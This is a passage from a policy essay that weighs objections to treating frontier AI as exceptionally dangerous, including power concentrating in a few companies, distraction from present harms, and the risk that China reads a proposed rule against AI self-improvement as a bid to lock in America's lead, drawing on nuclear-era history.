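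Exceptional dangers can also justify giving a few people exceptional power. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Burnham told the committee that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors," but someone would have to decide who the good actors are.

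Finally, fear of a catastrophe can distract people from harms already happening. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, a short piece from Stanford University's center for international security (CISAC), calls the nuclear war comparison misleadingly simple. It suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison, in which damage spreads through connected systems in complex and uncertain ways. It lists disinformation and political polarization among the disruptions AI is already causing.

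These objections are serious, but calling a technology ordinary does not prevent most of these dangers. Eisenhower's government called small nuclear weapons ordinary while it greatly enlarged the arsenal, and Western governments kept information about radiation secret. The people who insisted that the weapons were different mostly wanted more openness about fallout. Burnham's guardrails also include disclosure and independent checks, so treating a technology as special does not require keeping it secret.

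Attention to extreme risks does not always draw attention away from ordinary ones. Burnham's announcement also covered a review of government cyber defenses, a bill requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defenses, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. But ministers and legislators have limited time, and a compact on AI self-improvement would not obviously help counter disinformation.

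The objection about power is the hardest to answer. Only a few companies could come close to Burnham's line, and they know the most about where to draw it. Karpf's objection is mainly an argument for public regulation, which a government could adopt without treating AI as ordinary. But elected officials would need independent experts with real access, or they would end up writing the companies' preferences into law.

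Rival countries will have the same worry. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz reports, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in America's nuclear lead. They say the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Each policy can be defended on its own, but together they could make Chinese leaders see a rule against AI self-improvement much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan, as an attempt to lock in America's lead. That could change if China's own developers are frightened enough to want such a rule.
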